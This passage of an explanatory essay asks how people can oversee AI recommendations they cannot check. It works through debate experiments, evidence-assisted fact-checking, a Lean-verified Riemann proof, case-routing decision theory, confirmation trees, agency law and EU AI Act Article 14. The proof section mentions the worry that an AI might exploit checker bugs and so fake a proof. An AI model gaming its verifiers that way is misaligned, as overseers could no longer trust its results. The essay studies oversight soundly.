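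However, the opponent could also invent a reading, and the operator couldn't tell. Software that compares every quoted reading with the sensor log would stop either AI from inventing readings, and each could quote lines that the other had left out. The operator would still have to judge what the readings mean, and the software would confirm only that a reading is in the log, not that it is accurate.

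*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and co-authors gave debaters a text that the judges could not read, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges who could not read the text, and that judges did better when the debaters were made more persuasive. But Zachary Kenton and co-authors found the same year that when debaters had no text hidden from the judges, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by themselves. These earlier results suggest that debate works best when it brings out evidence the judge lacks, as it would at the sealed pipe.

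Carro and colleagues tested a different gap, in which the debaters were more capable than the judges or knew more about the subject, but had no text that the judges couldn't see. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They argued about pairs of claims on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

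People chose the true claim 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage because the debate group happened to start below 50 per cent. Switching answers at random would have raised that group's accuracy toward 50 per cent, but not the consultancy group's, which started above 50 per cent.

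AI judges without an artificially induced belief gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. The better judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest this is why their AI judges gained less than the judges in Khan's experiments, who could not have known what was in the hidden text. The results are a warning about using a weak AI as a judge, but they don't show how well a capable AI would judge if the debaters had sensor readings it lacked.

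Using several AI judges did not solve the problem. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain, and making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. When the copies discussed a case without having to agree, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone incorrect one. The reverse happened in panels of different models.

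Debate also has a version of the shared-error problem. If both debaters are copies of the same model, and that model has no information linking a certain vibration pattern to a later rupture, the operator will hear two opposing arguments that both leave out this important warning sign.

### AI help for human fact-checkers

An AI can also help a human checker by finding evidence and leaving the judgment to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Participants checked 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models, and another AI that the researchers built searched the web and rated the same sentences. This AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for the majority view of each sentence's raters.

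People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they did better on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. The majority view among people was right for 71.3 per cent of these sentences, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. Using people's ratings for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then gave people various kinds of help with the difficult sentences. The most useful was a list of search results with quotations from web pages. Software guaranteed that each quotation came from the page, though the page itself could be wrong. When the AI's own rating was right, people who saw this evidence rated 79.3 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for those without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Having people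 rate the difficult sentences with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. In another condition, people saw one complete argument for each of the two answers, as in a single-turn debate. This prevented over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right, perhaps because people ignored both arguments. The debaters never answered each other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

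The evidence also stopped helping as people gained experience. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. People were now less accurate when they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence than when they had no help. An employer who tests such a tool on new staff could therefore keep using it after they no longer benefit from it.

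Fact-checkers can use an AI this way because other people have published evidence about the sentences being checked, but nobody has published any about today's pressure in the sealed pipe.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

A computer can check a mathematical claim without judging how plausible the argument sounds. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof was released only as code in a language called Lean, with no paper explaining the argument.

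The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months, but the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

A Lean proof spells out every step in a form that a computer can test against fixed logical rules. A small program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose those steps or whether a person or an AI wrote them.

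The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what the communities confirmed:

- The formal statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
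- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

A proof might also assume what it is supposed to show. Somebody could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists the axioms behind the main theorems and finds only the three standard ones.

The checkers can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being asked to. Using several checkers is like getting a second opinion, and helps only if they don't share the same bug. Checkers are less likely to share a bug than language models are to share an error, because different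 people wrote the checkers in different programming languages. Breitner also created con-leche, a formally verified checker used on the Riemann proof.

No checker can verify that the formal statement means what people intended. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* illustrates this with related theorems in the same release, about functions similar to the zeta function. In two of them, the statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If it also covered a real part of exactly 0, it would include zeros that are not on the line, and would be false. Covering too few zeros would be a more dangerous mistake, because the statement might then be easy to prove, and the computer would accept the proof even though the real problem remained unsolved.

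People therefore still had to read the statement, but it is only a few lines long. They also had reason to trust that nobody had tailored it to the proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that added it to Mathlib more than a year earlier.

### Why a proof cannot vouch for a sensor

The plant could use the same method for part of its problem. Suppose the managers want the AI to recommend shutting the valve whenever the pressure reaches 80 bar, and the sensor is accurate to within 2 bar. The engineers program the AI to recommend a shutdown at any reading of 78 bar or more. They can prove that the AI will recommend a shutdown whenever the true pressure is at least 80 bar, provided the sensor is as accurate as they assume. Unlike a random audit, the proof covers every possible reading, including those that have never occurred.

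Suppose the sensor drifts and reads 5 bar too low. At a true pressure of 82 bar, it reads 77 and the AI leaves the valve open. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the case where the sensor is accurate to within 2 bar. No computer can establish the sensor's accuracy by examining the proof, since that accuracy is a fact about a device inside the casing. Someone has to test the sensor or compare it with another instrument.

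The engineers could also prove the wrong thing. If they required only that the AI *display* a shutdown recommendation, the proof would hold even if the message appeared an hour late. And many recommendations are predictions that don't follow from any agreed set of rules. An AI that has learned from thousands of past failures to recognize a dangerous vibration pattern may be right that a pipe will probably burst, but the engineers couldn't prove it formally.

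| Check | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI | The two models rarely make the same mistake | Errors from shared training, missing evidence or a shared sensor |
| Debate | One debater can find the flaw, and the judge can recognize the better argument | A flaw that neither debater knows about, or a false claim the judge cannot test |
| Formal proof | The formal statement means what people intended, its premises are true and the checker works | A badly chosen statement, or a false premise such as an accurate sensor |

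All three checks could miss a problem at the sealed pipe, because they all start from the drifted sensor's readings. The plant may therefore gain more from a second instrument than from a second AI. For example, a microphone on the outside of the casing could pick up the sound of a leak while the pressure sensor still reads normal, and a single AI could notice the mismatch.

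## Who should decide when the recommendation cannot be checked?

Until the plant has a second instrument, its managers still need a way to decide about the valve. They could let the AI decide, let the operator decide without the AI, or show him the recommendation and give him the final say. They could also postpone the decision until someone has better evidence, or take a safer action that they can undo. The best choice depends on how often the AI is right, how serious a mistake would be and what the operator knows.

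### What each option is worth

Suppose the operator shut the valve this morning and the AI now recommends reopening it. If the pipe is sound, reopening gains a day's production. If the pipe is failing, it will leak, and the repair will cost nine days' production. Leaving the valve shut gains and loses nothing. If the AI is right with probability *p*, reopening is worth an average of

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

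days of production. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. In general, an action that gains *G* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong is worthwhile only if *p* is above L/(G + L).

At *p* = 0.95, reopening is worth an average of 0.5 days. If an engineer could open the casing and make certain, the operator would reopen only the sound pipes. He would gain a day in 95 cases out of 100 and lose nothing in the other five, for an average gain of 0.95 days. The inspection is therefore worth up to 0.45 days' production to the plant, the expected loss it prevents (a 5 per cent chance of losing nine days).

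An inspection is worth most when the decision is close. It is worth 0.9 days at *p* = 0.9 but only 0.09 days at *p* = 0.99, because at that point it rarely changes what the operator does. At *p* = 0.8, he should leave the valve shut unless he can check. An inspection is worth 0.8 days there because it lets him reopen the sound pipes.

An imperfect check can be nearly as good as a perfect one. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a gauge that is equally accurate and errs independently would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.88. A dial that repeats the AI's own sensor would not raise the average, because it would never change the decision.

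The options compare as follows at *p* = 0.95:

| Option | Average result, in days of production |
|---|---|
| Operator decides without the AI | 0 |
| Operator has the final say but no evidence, and rejects a fifth of recommendations | 0.40 |
| AI decides | 0.50 |
| Open the valve partway | 0.52 |
| Wait for an inspection that costs a quarter of a day's production | 0.70 |

In the first row, the operator knows only that four in five such pipes are sound, which is too few to justify reopening the valve fully. If opening it partway gains 0.6 days when the pipe is sound and loses one day when it is failing, that option beats both reopening fully and leaving the valve shut for *p* between about 0.63 and 0.95.

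Waiting is possible here only because a shut valve is safe. The operator had one minute in the original emergency, but shutting the valve was the cautious choice, and he could reopen it later. The managers could therefore let the AI shut valves by itself and require an inspection before anyone reopens them. That doesn't work when every option is dangerous, for example when operating now and waiting could each harm a surgeon's patient.

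The rule also needs a reliable estimate of *p*. The operator could just about justify a value of 0.9 by checking thirty past recommendations to reopen a valve and finding no errors, but not by relying on a general impression of the AI.

### Sending each case to whoever does better

The table treats all recommendations alike, but an AI's confidence may vary from pipe to pipe. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to divide such cases between people and an AI. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI (GPT-4o without internet access) gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to be well calibrated. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

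A designer could divide the cases in countless ways and show people all, some or none of the AI's probabilities, so testing every arrangement is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured a single curve, V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the AI's probability *x*. Their main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose which probabilities to show. Under this assumption, V(x) is all a designer needs to know about people's behavior to find the best arrangement, so they call it a *sufficient statistic*.

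The AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should let the AI decide when this probability exceeds V(x), and give the other cases to people.

The curve's shape also determines how much to tell people. Suppose the designer shows people the average of two different probabilities instead of the exact figures. If the curve bends upward (is *convex*), people are less accurate at the average than they are, on average, at the two original values, so the designer should show the exact figures. If it bends the other way, for example because people stop making an effort when the AI seems confident, vaguer information can be better.

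In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from the AI. But when the probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability was approximately convex, so the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its exact probability.

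The researchers then tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
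| AI when confident, otherwise people with the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. The best policy did better than the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, and better than giving people the final say on everything by 2.6. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases well between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made almost no difference, since a probability near 50 per cent gives them little information.

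People with the final say did worse than they could have because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's probability properly would have added only 0.1. They expect that exaggerating the AI's probabilities to make people follow it more often would backfire, because people would eventually learn to discount the exaggeration and would no longer have the exact figures.

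A better AI leaves people less to contribute. The 2026 revision uses the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right 86.4 per cent of the time. The best policy would still have people decide 13.9 per cent of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7 per cent. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0 per cent. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so some of the answers marked wrong were correct.

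### If people cannot look anything up

Participants reported using outside sources for 64 per cent of the statements in the first stage. The operator at the sealed pipe has no outside sources, so the policy has to change even though the method still applies.

If a person has no evidence except the AI's probability, he can't be more accurate than the AI at any probability it gives. When that probability is 50 per cent, he will be right half the time, compared with 62 per cent for the participants. Giving him the decision therefore never improves accuracy, and the 1.6-point gain disappears. The cases that Agarwal and colleagues would send to people should go to somebody who can get evidence, such as an engineer who can open the casing. If nobody can, the plant should take the safe action.

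An uninformed operator might not follow the AI even when doing so is his best option. In the experiment, people who did not use outside sources were especially overconfident. They had less evidence than the others but still stated extreme probabilities. Those people could have searched and may have thought they knew the answer, so the experiment does not directly measure the sealed pipe case.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a closer match, a 2025 working paper by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which the AI had all the information the person had. People made better decisions when the AI simply recommended one action or the other than when it gave its exact probability, although letting the AI decide would have been better still. If a law or company rule requires the operator to decide, the plant might do better to show him "reopen" or "leave shut" than "93 per cent". The designers would have to set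 the cut-off for "reopen" at 90 per cent instead of 50, to reflect how serious a leak would be.

The method could also mislead the plant if operators had a dial connected to the AI's sensor, because Agarwal and colleagues' assumption usually fails when people's evidence overlaps heavily with the AI's. The overlap was small in their experiment, where people's unaided judgments correlated with the AI's at 0.13 to 0.20.

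### Independent judgments instead of advice

In all these arrangements, anyone who sees the AI's answer sees it before giving their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

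The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They combined judgments that people had made without AI, rather than running new experiments, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

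The tree did better because people rarely change their minds. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed, the person adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time, while the independent tiebreaker chose it 71 per cent of the time. But tiebreakers were worse at catching the AI's errors. They rejected wrong AI answers in 47 per cent of disagreements, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice.

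That weakness matters when errors do serious harm. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, the tree would reject about 80 fewer right answers per 1,000 cases than advised people would, but accept about 27 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, those 27 errors do as much harm as 243 rejections, far more than the 80 avoided, and it is better to let advised people decide. A hospital or plant should therefore not choose the tree on accuracy alone.

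The tree also requires people who can solve the problem themselves. In its simplest form, with two possible answers and independent errors, its accuracy is

2hp + h²(1 − 2p),

where *h* is each person's accuracy and *p* is the AI's. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and two people who are right 80 per cent of the time, the tree is right 93 per cent of the time. With two operators who can only guess, it is right 70 per cent of the time, far worse than the AI alone. Each person must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for the tree to beat this AI. Berger and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, the tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons.

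The plant could keep the useful part of this design by choosing a second person with better access to evidence. Berger and colleagues suggest senior diagnosticians for this role in hospitals, since only a minority of cases would reach them. At the plant, the tiebreaker could be an engineer with a microphone on the casing. The first operator would still need some evidence of his own, or his disagreements would send the engineer cases at random.

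### Who answers for a mistake

The calculations so far favor taking the decision away from an operator who has no evidence. The usual reason for leaving it with him anyway is accountability. If the pipe leaks, the neighbors can demand an explanation from the operator, and his employer can discipline him.

The objection is that he would be blamed for an error he had no power to prevent. Punishing him can't make him better at detecting bad recommendations, and it can make his decisions worse. Suppose he expects to lose his job over a leak, and so treats a leak as if it would stop production for 30 days instead of nine. He will then reopen the valve only if the AI is right more than 96.8 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, he will leave every valve shut, and the plant will lose the 0.5 days of production that each recommendation was worth on average. If he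 knows instead that nobody will blame him for following the AI, he can approve every recommendation without checking anything.

Defenders of the human decision-maker can reply that he should answer only for what he controls. He can follow the agreed procedure, report a frozen display and refuse to use the AI on any kind of pipe it hasn't been tested on. This division is sensible, but it also means he shouldn't have to answer for an undetected sensor fault. The managers chose to do without a second gauge, the engineers decided how often to test the sensor, and the developer knew how the AI performed in trials. They could have prevented the leak, so holding them accountable gives them a reason to prevent another.

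This reply also has a weakness, because when responsibility is spread across a company and its suppliers, each can blame the others. A named operator at least gives an injured person someone to approach. The plant can meet that need by naming a manager who is responsible for the whole arrangement, including the decision to rely on the AI.

A separate reason to involve humans is *contestability*, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision. A rejected loan applicant may want someone to correct a mistake in her file. A loan officer who sees only the AI's score cannot reconsider the case, so the applicant needs a reviewer with access to the file, time to read it and authority to change the result. The reviewer need not be the person who approved the original decision. If a decision cannot be undone, a later review may bring compensation but cannot prevent the harm, which is another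 reason to prefer reversible actions.

The argument from values is stronger than it first appears, because managers who decide in advance how many days of production a leak is worth cannot foresee every situation. Suppose the operator knows that a maintenance crew is working beside the pipe tonight. A leak would now be as bad as losing 99 days of production, so he should reopen the valve only if the AI is right more than 99 per cent of the time. He can't judge whether the pipe is sound, but he knows better than the AI how much harm a leak would do tonight, so he has good reason to override a recommendation based on the usual harm.

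If the designers anticipated facts like the crew's location, he could enter it into the system and let it recalculate. For facts they didn't anticipate, he needs the power to stop the action, at least where stopping is safe. A veto limited to reasons such as the crew's location would let him act on what he knows without having to guess about the pipe.

### What agency law expects of a better-informed agent

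Long before AI, clients relied on lawyers and companies on directors, often because they lacked the expertise to do the work themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law on such relationships to AI. Under this law, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal* and is subject to the principal's control.

Agency law puts duties on the agent rather than requiring the principal to check everything the agent does. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, under which an agent must make a reasonable effort to provide facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. The duty covers facts the agent knows and some that the agent should know. In a dispute, the agent has to show that the disclosure was sufficient. The agent must also be honest, act loyally for the principal's benefit and sometimes ask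 what an unclear instruction means.

By this standard, an AI that recommends reopening the valve should mention an ambiguous pressure reading and, if its instructions don't say how much a leak matters, ask. Kolt discusses adding a presumption of disloyalty, which would require an AI to explain how its actions serve the user unless there was evidence that they did.

These duties are hard to transfer to AI. Researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI "knows", so a court would struggle to decide whether it had withheld something. The usual incentives, such as fines, may not work on a system with no money of its own. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, such as misreading an unfamiliar vibration, and loyalty doesn't prevent those. Under the Restatement, an agent must have legal capacity, so in practice a person or company would have to bear the duties on the AI's behalf.

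Monitoring is the traditional backup, but a principal who hires an agent for expertise she lacks can never fully check the work. Kolt argues that AI makes this problem worse because it can act at superhuman speed and scale, and he concludes that human oversight alone is inadequate. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' activities visible and assign liability. At the plant, that could mean a sensor log that the developer cannot alter and a contract that specifies who pays for a leak.

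### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as of 27 July 2026.

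The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, for which the original date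 was 2 August 2026. The official text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

Whether the plant's AI is high-risk depends partly on what its provider intends it to do. One way to qualify is as a *safety component*, which the amendment narrows to systems intended by their provider to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An AI sold to prevent ruptures could fit this definition, but one sold only to increase output would not. The system must also meet other conditions, such as being part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment.

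If Article 14 did apply, the operator at the sealed pipe could meet much of it. He could learn the AI's error rate, know about automation bias, understand what "reopen" means and press a stop button. He would have more trouble detecting malfunctions. He might notice that the AI had stopped updating, but not that its sensor had drifted.

The article requires separate verification only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. They could not do that without evidence. The article does not say that an overseer must be able to verify every recommendation, so a company could argue that other systems need less.

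A regulator could answer that oversight must be effective and reduce risk, and that an operator who can only guess meets neither requirement. This seems the better reading for a dangerous plant, at least if the operator is the only safeguard. The operator could still be part of a lawful arrangement if the provider and the plant supplied an independent alarm, a tested procedure and a safe way to stop. Courts may have to decide how much of this the article requires.

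The requirement about automation bias would do little for the operator at the sealed pipe. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The operator's problem comes entirely from his context, and a reminder about over-reliance does not tell him which recommendations to reject.
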